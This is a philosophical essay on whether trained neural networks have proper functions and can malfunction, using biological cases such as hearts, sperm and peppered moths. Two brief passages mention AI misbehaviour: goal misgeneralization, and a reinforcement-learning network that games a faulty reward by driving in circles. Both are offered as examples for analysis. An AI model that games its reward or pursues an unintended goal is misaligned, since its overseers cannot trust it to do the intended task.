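# Malfunction, Misgeneralization and Whether Trained Networks Have Proper Functions

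## Proper functions, training, and the question about failure

The proper function of a thing is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to what it merely does or happens to be useful for. Philosophers of biology apply the term mainly to organs and instincts, and their stock example is the heart, which is supposed to pump blood. A heart that stops endangers the patient, but it also falls short of a standard that applies to it because it is a heart. Philosophers call this feature of functions their normativity, in a non-moral sense of the word.

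Artificial neural networks also fail. Suppose engineers train a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. The network labels such photographs almost perfectly, but when given a picture of a cow on a beach, it labels the cow a camel.

The heart has changed, since its muscle no longer contracts, but the network is the same as it was yesterday and handles the new picture in the way training shaped it to handle pictures. Whether the two failures are of the same kind depends on whether the network has a proper function. Many philosophers hold that a thing has a proper function only if it could malfunction, so it is hard to separate the question of whether the network has a proper function from the question of whether it can malfunction.

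### The selected-effects theory

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise with every beat. Both effects are useful, since doctors listen to the noise, but only pumping is the heart's function. Even a complete list of the heart's effects would not explain this difference.

The selected-effects theory uses history to distinguish an item's function from its accidental effects. An item's proper function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier items of its kind. Ancestral hearts that pumped well kept animals alive long enough to breed, which is part of why hearts exist today. Their noise came with the pumping and did nothing to spread hearts, so it is an accidental effect, even though it has since become useful.

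In Larry Wright's early version of the idea, from 1973, a thing's function is roughly the effect that explains why the thing is there. This definition is too broad. Christopher Boorse imagined a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, a case that Butlin (2022) recalls in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Wright's definition would make poisoning people the leak's function, which nobody thinks it is.

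In Ruth Millikan's version, an item's proper function depends on its history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) summarises two ways an item can have one. It may be a copy of earlier items that produced some effect, and exist partly because they produced it. Or it may come from a device that has a function of its own and normally performs that function by making items of this sort, in which case the item has a derived function. Karen Neander's 1991 formulation stays closer to biology. It says that an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Philosophers who base theories of mental content on functions usually allow those functions to come from natural selection or "some other similar process", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's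 *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Whether trained neural networks have proper functions depends largely on how similar that other process has to be.

The theory's defenders prize it above all for what it makes of broken things. A diseased heart may be quite unable to pump, yet pumping is still what it is for. Millikan treats such cases as the central problem for any account of function, and argues that accounts which look only at a thing's present powers cannot solve it. The best known of these comes from Robert Cummins, who equates an item's function with the capacity by which it contributes to some larger system. A heart that cannot pump lacks the capacity, so on this account it lacks the function too, and there is nothing left for it to fail at. (Clouds, meanwhile, arguably come out with the function of making rain.)

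Millikan objects to a looser account on which the diseased heart counts as a pump because hearts typically pump. This account doesn't explain why a heart that cannot pump belongs in the same category as hearts that can. Resemblance doesn't explain it, because a piece of driftwood can look just like an oar without being one. Appealing to what the heart would do under normal conditions doesn't explain it either, unless someone can say which conditions are normal. Being under water is normal for a shark but not for a mouse. Defining normal conditions as those in which the thing works properly is circular, and if they were defined as average conditions, they would change if someone sent most of the world's mice into space. Millikan concludes that any sensible answer has to mention the conditions in which the creature's ancestors survived.

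A trait's history explains how it can have a function that it is constitutionally unable to perform. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) argues that a trait's past determines which function it has, while its present state determines whether it can perform that function. Garson adds that much of medicine would make no sense if this were impossible, since a large part of medicine is documenting how body parts fail. Garson gives equal weight to another merit of the theory, that functions explain why things exist. For example, zebras have stripes partly because stripes deterred biting flies.

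Millikan readily accepts an awkward consequence of the theory. If a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person formed by cosmic accident, its heart-like organ would pump as well as any heart but would have no proper function, because it would have no history of selection. Millikan also argues that the duplicate has no purposive parts because none of its parts could be defective or fail. The inference from "it could not fail" to "it has no function" matters a good deal for neural networks.

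### What training does to a network

A neural network is a large mathematical formula containing many adjustable numbers, its parameters (also called weights). AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, takes in a picture and returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories. Before training the parameters have small random values and the outputs are worthless. Training consists of one cycle that a program repeats a great many times. The program feeds in a picture, compares the output with the correct label, and scores the error by a formula called the loss. It then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. For a parameter *w* the rule, which *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes in other symbols, is

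new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂C/∂*w*

where C is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small preset number that controls the size of the step. The name for this procedure is gradient descent.

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies correct answers. The system acts and receives a number, the reward. Butlin describes DQN, a system that reached human-level performance on Atari video games, with the pixels on the screen as its input, joystick moves as its output and the game score as its reward. Many good moves earn nothing at the time, so the system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move it corrects that estimate in proportion to

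R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ the new situation, a′ the best action there and γ a discount on later rewards. If a move leads to a situation from which high scores are within reach, its own estimate goes up. Over many games credit travels backwards from the reward to the moves that made it possible.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually go through several kinds of training. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and each adjustment to the network makes the actual next token more probable. Developers then train it further, often using human judgments about which of two answers is better.

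In all these cases, the parameters change only in response to training inputs. The statistical population these inputs come from is the training distribution, and an input is off-distribution if it differs systematically from that population. For the cow-and-camel network, the cow on the beach is off-distribution, but a new photograph of a cow in a meadow is not, even though the network has never processed that photograph. Engineers often freeze the parameters once the network performs well enough. What it then does with cows on beaches results from many small adjustments that were all made in response to other inputs.

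### Whether training gives a network functions

A network in training does not have offspring, so its weights are not copies of earlier weights. If only copies can have direct proper functions, the weights have none, and claiming that they do would require extending the theory to things that are not copies.

Garson widens the definition of function for reasons unrelated to computers. Neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. An infant who finds that a piercing cry brings a parent more reliably than a soft one will keep using the piercing cry. Garson therefore defines a function as an activity that caused a trait's differential reproduction, *or its differential retention*, in a population. He argues that retention, like copying, explains why the trait is there and leaves room for malfunction, so requiring copying is arbitrary.

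Butlin applies a similar idea to machines. Training keeps the combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. In AlexNet, pictures of pandas cause a certain pattern of activity that produces the output "panda", and the weights responsible tend to persist through further training because they do this. On Butlin's account, their function is the activity that caused them to stabilise. AlexNet has functions in this sense but no goals. Reinforcement learning also produces goals that belong to the whole system, because it retains actions for what they contribute to reward over a whole episode.

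Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make the parallel case for language models. They think that some of a model's internal states can be about the world, because training selected them for carrying information about it. If human judges prefer the more truthful of two answers and developers adjust the model to match, the adjustment favours internal states that track how things are, so tracking how things are becomes their function. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as their most straightforward argument, and are more tentative about models trained on text prediction alone. Their best example of such a model is a small network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found states in it that encode the position on the board, and when they altered those states, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. Functions still depend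 on history, so a network whose random starting values happened to match those of a trained model exactly would have no functions, for the same reason that Millikan's accidental duplicate has none.

On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain. This is differential retention, but no rock has the function of resisting erosion. Garson's latest definition excludes rocks by requiring a population whose members affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. But that seems to exclude neural networks too, because there is only one set of weights at any moment of training, and it does not compete with the set it replaced. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) looks for the missing variety inside the network, in the many random patterns present at the start, some of which gradient descent amplifies. The analogy is reasonable, but it does not show that the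 patterns share a resource in Garson's sense. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, rejects widening the definition at all and defends the requirement of reproduction.

Selection may not require a population. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that adaptation needs only variation, states that differ in how long they persist, and enough continuity for each step to build on the last. Arthur illustrates this with a single combination lock that has 23 lettered wheels. At one guess per second, random spinning would take about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes.

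Arthur counts neural networks among the instances. They fit the recipe loosely in one respect, because the recipe requires random variation and gradient descent calculates the direction of each change. A new weight value is therefore set before it has done anything useful. The next step looks more like selection, since weights that already give the right output produce little error and so mostly stay as they are, which means they persist because of what they do. Still, Arthur sets out to explain adaptation and does not define function, so a critic can accept the explanation and still deny that the result is supposed to do anything.

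Another objection concerns what training selects for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, argues that language models have trouble meeting the requirement of a selection history, and that this problem has not been examined enough. It concludes that the internal states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly holds that a model's selection history gets its connection with the world from the people who rate the answers. These are serious objections to the claim that language models represent the world, but they are much weaker against the claim that training confers functions, because tracking word statistics can itself be a state's function.

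Derived functions, which Millikan's definition allows, offer a way around the dispute about copying. In a criticism that Garson reports, Brandon Conley uses them to give functions to synapses that do not reproduce. The mechanism that prunes synapses has a function, and the synapses inherit theirs from it. Training algorithms look comparable. People design and copy them because they produce networks that do useful things, so a network might inherit a function from its training algorithm even if its weights never underwent selection. Butlin makes the related point that forms of learning themselves have functions, which come from natural selection or design.

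### Possible verdicts on a failure

Even if we assume that training confers proper functions, there are at least five possible accounts of what happened when the network labelled the beach cow "camel".

- The network malfunctioned. It has the function of labelling cows as cows, and it failed because of something defective in itself, like the diseased heart.
- A sound network failed to perform its function. Nothing in it is defective, but the conditions were wrong for it, as they are for a healthy heart in a body that has lost its blood.
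- The network performed a function that nobody wanted. What training favoured was a response to sand, and by that standard "camel" was correct. The engineers have a grievance, but the network did what it was supposed to do.
- The output was an accidental effect, like the thump of the heart. Training favoured certain responses to grass and sand in the photographs it used, and what those same weights do with a beach cow is a by-product.
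- The network did something new that has acquired, or might acquire, a novel function, meaning a function for an effect that its earlier history did not select. This is far-fetched for one wrong label. It is less so for an unplanned behaviour that users come to rely on and developers then preserve.

Some of these can be true together, but only the first is a malfunction. A malfunction is a failure caused by the item's own defective state, while non-performance is any failure to produce the effect. An accidental effect may occur just where a sound network fails to perform, and "camel" could easily be a case of both. Writers on function do not always distinguish malfunction from non-performance. Garson, for example, explains normativity as the possibility that a trait fails to function, and treats malfunctioning as another name for the same thing.

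The cow-and-camel network's error is simple. In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in unfamiliar conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the intended one. Whether to call this a malfunction is more contentious, because so much of the system evidently still works.

A sceptic about network functions can now argue that a thing has a proper function only if it could malfunction, that the bad behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs always falls under one of the other verdicts, and that trained networks therefore have no proper functions unless they can malfunction in some other situation. Hearts are supposed to be a clear case of something that can malfunction, but Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that on the selected-effects theory even hearts cannot.

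## What malfunction requires

Judging that argument requires knowing what would count as a malfunction. Karen Neander proposed in 1995 that a part malfunctions when it cannot do what selection favoured it for. Most parts have a series of such effects, each producing the next. For example, the heart's pumping circulates blood, which supplies cells with nutrients. Neander's test concerns only the first and most specific effect, which for the heart is pumping.

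Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, retell Neander's example of a mammal that is infertile because its Fallopian tubes are blocked. Its ovaries can no longer help to produce young, although selection favoured ovaries partly because they helped to do so. Biologists nevertheless don't say the ovaries are malfunctioning, since the ovaries still do their own job and the fault is in the tubes.

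Neander was willing to count the more remote effects as functions too, but Fagerberg and Garson hold that circulating blood is a function of the circulatory system, not of the heart. They borrow an argument from David Buller about car repair. If every part of a dead engine had the function of making the car go, every part would be failing, and a mechanic would have no more reason to replace the faulty part than any other.

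The two views agree that a network can fail without all of its parts malfunctioning. Suppose damage to the last layer of AlexNet makes the network label every picture "panda". The early layers still respond to edges and patches of colour, so they are not malfunctioning, even though they no longer help to classify anything.

### Not performing, being unable and performing rarely

A stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or has swallowed poison. In either case the stomach isn't performing its function, but only the poisoned stomach malfunctions, because the runner's could digest if the runner sat down.

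Whether an item can perform its function depends on the conditions, since no heart can pump without blood. *Do ecosystems have functions?* therefore defines malfunction as being unable to produce the selected effect "under the relevant conditions". Millikan calls these Normal conditions, with a capital N. They are the conditions that explain how earlier items performed the function on the occasions that led to selection.

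Whether something is malfunctioning also depends on its age. Schwartz (2007) points out in *Defining Dysfunction* that newly hatched chicks cannot fly and young babies cannot walk, but there is nothing wrong with their wings or legs. Likewise, a network that cannot yet tell cows from camels after a hundred steps of training is not malfunctioning.

An item can have a function that it rarely performs, as Millikan's example of sperm shows. In humans, cattle, sheep and rabbits, many millions of sperm enter the female at once, but most die on the way and very few reach the surface of an egg. Fertilizing eggs is still their function, because sperm exist today as a result of the few that succeeded. In Millikan's terms, sperm Normally fertilize eggs, where the capital letter marks a claim about how sperm perform their function when they do perform it, not how often they do.

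Most sperm never fertilize an egg, but most of these are not defective. A sperm that swims well but never meets an egg could have fertilized one. A sperm without a tail malfunctions because it could not have reached an egg.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary pictures like those it was trained on. Its errors are no reason to deny that its function is to label pictures. If sperm can have the function of fertilizing eggs when only one in many millions succeeds, a 95% success rate is enough for a classifier. The errors also don't show that it is malfunctioning, since it can evidently do the job.

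The comparison with sperm is limited. A healthy sperm usually fails because of where it ends up, but a classifier that mislabels a particular blurry calf does so because of its weights, and it will mislabel the same picture tomorrow. In a narrow sense, then, it is unable to label that picture correctly. This would be a small malfunction if its function were to label every picture correctly, but training favoured weights that did well on average, and the weights it retained also made mistakes. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* argues that even in organisms, mistakes cannot be analysed purely in terms of function and malfunction. The same seems true of the mislabelled calf, since nothing in the classifier is broken.

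At some error rate, though, we would start to say that something was broken. Schwartz calls the difficulty of deciding where that point is the line-drawing problem. An average heart expels about 60% of its blood with each beat. A 70-year-old whose heart expels 50% is still in the normal range, while one whose heart expels 20% has heart failure, even though that heart still pumps.

Which levels of performance selection favoured cannot tell us which are normal and which are dysfunctional. Schwartz shows this by imagining five variants of a trait, with expected reproduction of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Selection favours every variant except the worst over some other variant, and disfavours every variant except the best relative to some other, so it does not set a lowest acceptable level. Training likewise does not mark any particular error rate as good enough. Weights that are wrong 40% of the time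 replace weights that are wrong 60% of the time, and later give way to weights that are wrong 5% of the time.

Schwartz's own solution starts from how well the trait works across the present population. This is easy to apply when a network has many copies, because intact copies give nearly identical answers. If a thousand copies get 5% of pictures wrong and one gets 30% wrong, that one is faulty. The solution doesn't help with a network that has no copies. For a laser printer, the manufacturer's specifications determine how slow is too slow, but that standard comes from what people intended, not from what selection favoured.

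Perhaps there is no need to say exactly where malfunction begins. According to *Biological functions and dysfunctions* (2024), a trait is dysfunctional because it lacks the dispositions for which it was selected, and dysfunction can be a matter of degree. A copy that is wrong about 30% of pictures would then be more dysfunctional than one that is wrong about 10%.

### Davies's argument that nothing malfunctions

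All this assumes that a broken thing keeps its function. Davies denies that the selected-effects theory entitles anyone to assume it.

His argument relies on a distinction between two ways of sorting traits, which peppered moths illustrate. Before 1850, about 99% of the moths near Manchester had pale wings, which hid them from birds on lichen-covered trees. Soot then killed the lichen and blackened the trunks, and by the end of the century about 99% of the moths were dark. Davies calls wing colour a generic trait, and it comes in variants. Dark wings form a selected functional type, which contains only the variant that selection favoured. Pale wings did not hide a moth in sooty Manchester, but they were not malfunctioning dark wings, because they were a different variant that selection did not favour.

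Davies's argument, in which a token is an individual item such as one person's heart, runs roughly as follows.

1. Historical success defines a functional type, so its members are the tokens that have the property selection favoured.
2. A defective token lacks that property, either because it never had it or because disease or damage took it away.
3. A defective token is therefore not a member of the functional type, although it still belongs to the generic one.
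4. The standard that a function sets applies only to members of the functional type.
5. A defective token therefore cannot fall short of that standard, which means that it cannot malfunction.

Defenders of the theory will reject the first premise because they think descent from successful ancestors is enough for membership, whatever the descendant can do. Davies answers them with their own definition. It requires that past tokens of a trait T did something useful, that T was heritable, that the useful effect gave T's bearers an advantage over others, that they therefore left more offspring, and that tokens of T persisted as a result. In the early steps, "T" has to mean the variant that could produce the effect, since only that variant brought an advantage. If "T" keeps that meaning throughout, what persisted is also the variant that can produce the effect, so a heart that cannot pump is not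 an instance of T.

Reading "T" as the generic trait throughout would give pale wings the function of hiding moths against soot, simply because they are wings with a colour. Davies concludes that the theory either gives functions to far too many things or gives none to broken things. He accepts the second outcome because he thinks people who call a natural trait defective are projecting their own expectations onto it.

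Maarten Franssen objects that selection works on averages. A gene for building hearts can spread because most of the hearts it builds are useful, even if a few never beat. Those few still belong to the population whose success explains why hearts exist. This is a good objection to Davies's reading of the definition, but it does not explain why something that never beats counts as a heart.

### Sullivan-Bissett's reply

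Ema Sullivan-Bissett offers an explanation, but first narrows the problem. Even if a heart must be able to pump to belong to the functional type, a heart that pumped for sixty years and then stopped once had that ability. Davies assumes that it no longer belonged to the type once it stopped, but this does not follow from his point about keeping the meaning of "T" fixed, and he gives no separate argument for it. Acquired defects can therefore still be malfunctions, which leaves only defects present from birth to explain.

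To deal with those, she proposes two conditions. A token belongs to a functional kind, and has the function of doing F, if and only if

- (a) it has one of a set S of structural properties, and
- (b) it is causally and historically related to at least one earlier token that had one of the properties in S, had a property responsible for its doing F, and was selected for doing F.

The set S deliberately includes the structures of both working hearts and hearts that went somewhat wrong. Sullivan-Bissett suggests using gene expression to mark its limits, so that a heart is anything a body produces by a process within a reasonable range of the one that produced ancestral hearts. In Holt-Oram syndrome, a rare condition, a mutation in a single gene (TBX5) deforms the arms or hands and often leaves a defect in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Such a heart develops in nearly the usual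 way, so it counts as a heart and has the function of pumping. It malfunctions because it pumps badly. A shapeless lump of tissue in the chest would not meet condition (a), so it would not be a heart. Condition (b) excludes Millikan's accidental duplicate, which has the right structure but no ancestors. Ancestry alone would not make something a heart, because a person's lungs also descend from creatures with hearts.

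Sullivan-Bissett's reply refutes the claim that malfunction is impossible. Davies considered a very broad type and a very narrow one. Sullivan-Bissett describes a type in between, which is consistent with the selected-effects theory and can include items that never worked.

The boundary of the type is less clear, and the moths show that the problem extends beyond borderline lumps. A single gene makes the difference between pale and dark moths, and two dark moths can have pale young. Those young descend from successful dark moths, and their wings develop in nearly the same way. If one altered gene leaves a heart within the range, it is hard to see why one altered gene puts a pale wing outside it. Sullivan-Bissett would say that the range depends on which structures selection favoured and that no one can fix it in advance. She may be right, but until someone fixes it, her conditions don't distinguish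 a malfunctioning item from a healthy rival variant. She also leaves aside Davies's broader doubt about why past success should set any standard for the present.

### Dysfunction without history

Even if historical theories have trouble with malfunction, switching to Cummins's account, one of those Millikan rejected, would not help. It ties functions to present capacities, so a dysfunctional heart would have to be capable of pumping to have the function and incapable of pumping to be dysfunctional. Cummins himself accepted that this rules out dysfunction.

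Brandon Conley has since argued that the reasoning proves too much, because it would also imply that nobody could cure a failing heart. A curable heart must be capable of pumping efficiently, or no treatment would get it to do so, yet a failing heart is by definition incapable of it. The contradiction disappears once one specifies the conditions, since the heart cannot pump efficiently unaided but can with drugs or surgery.

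Conley's full account uses two kinds of condition. Triggering conditions set a capacity off, while basis conditions must already hold for the item to have the capacity. The same fact can count as either. Suppose a rocket's tank is empty. If the crew plan to fill it in the morning, an engineer may say that the rocket can launch, treating fuel as one of the triggers. If a villain is running towards the launch button, everyone will be relieved that the rocket cannot launch, treating fuel as part of the basis.

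Let T be the set of triggering conditions for a capacity and B the set of its basis conditions. Two capacities D₁ and D₂ to do the same thing belong to the same class if

T₁ ∪ B₁ = T₂ ∪ B₂

which means that they require the same conditions in total. D₁ ranks below D₂ if T₁ contains everything in T₂ and something more, so that more has to happen before the item performs. One capacity in the class, D*, serves as the standard. An item is dysfunctional if it has the function and the highest-ranking capacity it possesses in that class is below D*.

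The right ratio of muscle strength to blood pressure is already part of the basis of a healthy heart's capacity to pump. A doctor still has to bring about that ratio in a failing heart, so the failing heart has only a lower-ranking capacity to pump. Circulation depends on pumping in the same way in both cases, which is why Conley thinks the failing heart keeps its function.

The account does not say which capacity is D*. Conley lists statistics, evolutionary history and designers' intentions among the possible ways to choose it, so the choice may still depend on history. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, argues that all the mainstream theories of this kind refer to history somewhere, and that Cummins's needs it to make sense of dysfunction. Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, replies that Garson has misinterpreted them, because a theory can define function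 without history and still use history to decide what is normal. Conley seems right about the definitions, but the standard for what is normal then has to come from outside the theory of function, and for a trained network that standard is what is in dispute.

Networks are much easier to change than hearts, which creates a further difficulty. Given enough training, a network of random weights can learn to label cows. If training may count as a triggering condition, the random network already has a low-ranking capacity to label cows, and installing it in a cattle-sorting machine makes it a dysfunctional cow classifier. By the same reasoning, it could be a dysfunctional chess player. Conley allows restrictions on the conditions but leaves them to whatever fuller definition of function one adopts. Restrictions that exclude the random network would probably depend on what it was trained or designed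 for.

Organizational theories of function offer even less support for attributing functions to trained networks. They generally base a part's function on what it contributes to keeping the whole system in existence, and a file of frozen weights does nothing to maintain itself. *Organizational accounts of malfunction* (Barandiaran, 2025) examines how these theories treat malfunction.

### A corrupted copy

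To apply the historical account to networks, we have to decide what the token is. An abstract list of AlexNet's roughly 60 million parameters cannot break, because changing one number produces a different list. The natural choice of token is therefore a concrete stored copy, which can break, such as a file on a particular disk or the same numbers in the memory of a running computer. The natural choice of kind is the family of stored copies that descend from one trained original.

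For Millikan, one thing is a copy of another if it resembles the original because of what the original is like, so that a difference in the original would have led to a matching difference in the copy. A copied file clearly meets this condition. If two networks are trained separately on the same photographs, neither is a copy of the other, however alike they are, because changing one would not have changed the other.

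A downloaded network is a copy, unlike the weights in a training run, and it often exists because earlier copies worked well. If only copies can have direct functions, the download could have one that the original lacked, although the two contain the same numbers. It would be less odd to say that the original had a function too, either through retention, as Garson would allow, or through derivation from the training algorithm. Garson finds the appeal to derived functions ad hoc, while Roloff defends it in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*.

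Suppose the original cow-and-camel network does have the function of labelling cows, at least in meadows. Engineers copy it to a second computer, where it works for a month. One of its weights is 0.5, which the computer stores as 32 binary digits. A cosmic ray then flips the leading digit of the exponent, and the weight becomes roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. If this weight feeds the "camel" output, it can outweigh everything else in the network. The copy now labels cows in meadows as camels, while the original still labels the same photographs correctly.

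This is as clear a malfunction as a heart attack, because the copy can no longer do what it could do before, even with ordinary photographs and a computer that otherwise works. *Applying the functional abnormality ontology pattern to anatomical functions* states that if a heart loses its ability to pump while everything else stays the same, the heart's structure must have changed. In the copy, the structural change is the altered digit, which an engineer could point to.

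If the digit had flipped while the file was being copied, the second network would never have worked, and its defect would be like one present from birth. Sullivan-Bissett's conditions cover this case too. The copy descends from a network that training favoured for labelling cows, it was made by the usual copying process with one error, and all its other weights are correct. A file of random digits would be the equivalent of the lump of tissue. How similar two networks are in structure does not determine how similarly they perform, since one flipped digit can ruin a network, while tiny changes to every weight may leave its answers the same. This is not a problem for Sullivan-Bissett's conditions, which concern an item's structure and origin, not its performance.

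Millikan might hesitate to call either case a malfunction. Sullivan-Bissett reports that Millikan now considers true malfunctions very rare, because most failures can be explained by conditions that were not Normal. To compare their views, Sullivan-Bissett imagines a heart that cannot pump unaided because radiation disturbed its development. She would say the heart is malfunctioning, while Millikan would say it was produced under abnormal conditions. The network gives some reason to side with Sullivan-Bissett. Radiation explains how the copy became defective, but the defect has outlasted the radiation, and the copy would go on calling cows camels even in ordinary conditions.

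Some philosophers deny that software can malfunction in the way other artefacts can, and they may attribute the fault to the memory chip instead. The chip did fail, because it did not hold the digit it was supposed to hold. But its failure does not rule out a malfunction in the software too. When a blocked artery causes a patient's heart to fail, doctors conclude that both the artery and the heart are in a bad state.

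Trained networks can therefore malfunction if they have functions. This answers the sceptic who says that trained networks could never malfunction, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the original network had no function. Such a person can say that the corrupted copy has merely disappointed the people who relied on it, as Davies says of the diseased heart.

A changed structure is not always a defect. Suppose the engineers train another copy further, on sheep and goats, until it can no longer label cows. Its weights have changed far more than those of the corrupted copy, and it fails on the same photographs. But the new training favoured those changes for what they did, so this copy is more like a dark moth born to a pale family than a diseased heart.

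Suppose a network never learned the task because the engineers set the learning rate η too high. Each adjustment overshot, and after a week the network did no better than chance. It is as unable to label cows as the corrupted copy, but none of its weights persisted because they helped to label cows. On Butlin's account or Garson's, it does not have the function of labeling cows, so it cannot malfunction, and it resembles Millikan's driftwood more than a broken oar. The case is harder for anyone who relies on derived functions. If the training algorithm has the function of producing cow classifiers, its failed product might count as a defective classifier, depending on whether a run with one bad setting falls within the range of reasonable attempts. It seems simpler to say that the training run failed to produce a classifier at all.

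The intact network that calls the beach cow a camel differs from both. It learned its task, and none of its digits has flipped. It has lost no ability, because it would have given the same answer on the day its training ended. On Sullivan-Bissett's conditions, a heart that was malformed from the start counts as defective because earlier hearts could pump and were selected for doing so. The network is not defective in this way, because the training photographs included no cows on sand, so no earlier version of it was selected for labelling them. The engineers can repair the corrupted copy by copying the file again, but a fresh copy of the intact network will still call the beach cow a camel.

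## Failing because the environment has changed

If nothing in the network is defective, its error may be due to the photograph. Every cow in the training set stood on grass, but this one is on a beach with no grass. Healthy organs also fail when their surroundings lack something they depend on, and philosophers of biology and medicine have argued at length about how such failures differ from malfunctions.

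### Normal conditions

Millikan uses "Normal" for the conditions that explain an item's past successes, and these conditions often lie outside the item. Ancestral lungs put oxygen into the blood partly because the air contained oxygen, so oxygen in the air is a Normal condition for breathing. When a diver's tank runs empty, her lungs expand and contract as usual, but her blood gets no oxygen. Her lungs have failed to perform their function even though nothing is wrong with them, and her ancestors' lungs would have done no better.

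Restoring the Normal conditions is one way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. The diver's lungs work again at the surface, but lungs with advanced emphysema work badly there too.

The peppered moth passes the same test. Davies used pale moths to show that one variant is not a broken version of another, but pale wings also have their own function, which is to hide the moth. They did not hide it on sooty bark. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) points out that the moths still developed normally when their camouflage stopped working. A pale moth from blackened Manchester would have been camouflaged again on a lichen-covered tree, so its wings were undamaged even though soot had stopped them from hiding it.

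### Four kinds of mismatch

Cofnas defines mismatch as a change in the environment that makes traits less able, or unable, to produce the effects for which they were selected. The change need not be harmful. Mice may have mechanisms for escaping from cats, and where there are no cats these mechanisms never perform their function, but the mice are no worse off. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, prefer a definition that requires harm but does not require the trait to have been useful originally. Their definition suits conservation and public health, but Cofnas's is more useful here because a network can fail to perform its function without harming anyone.

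He distinguishes four types. The first two concern traits with a fixed effect, such as a wing pattern. The other two concern traits that have to respond to circumstances, such as a chameleon's skin, which has to match whatever surface the animal is sitting on.

In the first type, the trait does not develop properly. Hands have the function of grasping, but thalidomide in the womb can prevent arms and hands from forming. In a milder example, learning to read in childhood makes some genetically susceptible people short-sighted. The nearest equivalent for a network is disturbed training. For example, a faulty camera might turn most of the training photographs black, so that the network never learns to recognise cows. The comparison is loose, because a child's hands get their function from the hands of ancestors and so have it before the child grasps anything. This network, like the one whose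 learning rate was too high, may have no function to fail at.

This type also shows that a trait can be mismatched with its environment and also malfunction. The drug is part of the environment, but the hands still cannot grasp once it is gone. They resemble Sullivan-Bissett's example of a heart disturbed by radiation, and she would call both defective.

In the second type, the trait develops normally but has no effect, like the pale wings. Networks that fail in quite this way are hard to find, because most networks work by responding to an input, whereas a wing works without detecting anything. One example would be a network trained on pictures of woodland to turn random numbers into camouflage patterns for hunters' jackets. If the manufacturer starts selling the jackets in a desert, the network will still produce the patterns it was trained to produce, but they won't hide the hunters there.

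Cofnas also counts some failures of learning as failures caused by a changed environment. A hungry wild cat learns to hunt, but a housecat may learn that shaking its owner's hand produces a treat. The housecat gets fed, but its learning mechanism has not connected hunger with hunting, which is what selection favoured it for doing. Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. If a fault in a racing game awards points for driving in circles, training will produce a network that drives in circles. The mismatch is between the game and the training algorithm, and the trained network does what training favoured.

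The third type is misrepresentation. A jackdaw learns what a mate looks like from whoever rears it, which is a reliable method so long as jackdaws do the rearing. One that a human has reared will court humans when it matures. The case that scientists have documented best may be that of the aquatic insects which Lloyd and colleagues describe. These insects find water by looking for polarised light, and solar panels polarise light even more strongly than water does, so the insects lay their eggs on the panels. Researchers who added white borders to the panels made them between 10 and 26 times less attractive. (Cofnas also includes the philosopher Fred Dretske's marine bacteria, whose internal magnets steer them the wrong way in the other hemisphere.)

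Mistaking the cow on the beach for a camel seems to be a failure of this kind. Sand appeared with camels throughout training, as polarised light appeared with water throughout the insects' evolution. It is unclear what the network's internal state represents. If it represents a camel, the network has misrepresented the scene. If it represents sand, the network has represented the scene correctly, and the error comes from treating sand as a reason to answer "camel".

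That second reading would make the error an example of Cofnas's fourth type, in which the organism represents its surroundings correctly but its response no longer works. A hunting cat stalks, pounces, kills and eats, and because prey often escapes, its drive is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones. Shut in a room with a steady supply of mice that cannot escape, a cat first eats them, then kills them without eating, then catches them and lets them go, and finally only stalks them, though it still recognises them as mice. Similarly, a driving network trained in a small car and then installed in a loaded lorry might detect the stop line, brake at the distance that always worked in the car, and slide over the line. The parallel is close, except that some networks go straight from camera image to braking, and in these there may be no point at which representing ends and responding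 begins. A critic could equally say that such a network misrepresented the line's distance in terms of braking.

### Mismatch and dysfunction in medicine

This distinction matters to psychiatrists because they have to decide which kinds of suffering are disorders. On Jerome Wakefield's influential account, a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. Wakefield (2014) describes dysfunction as the inability of some part of the organism to perform its biological function. On this view, a person whose mental mechanisms work properly but are poorly suited to modern life may suffer a great deal without having a disorder.

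In *Toward an Evolutionary Taxonomy of Treatable Conditions*, Cosmides and Tooby (1999) accept the definition and add that doctors have good reason to treat many conditions that are not disorders. They list 22 kinds of these conditions. Their simplest example is the craving for fat, salt and sugar, which were scarce when the craving evolved. Where fast food is easy to get, the craving contributes to heart disease and tooth decay, even though the mechanism behind it works properly.

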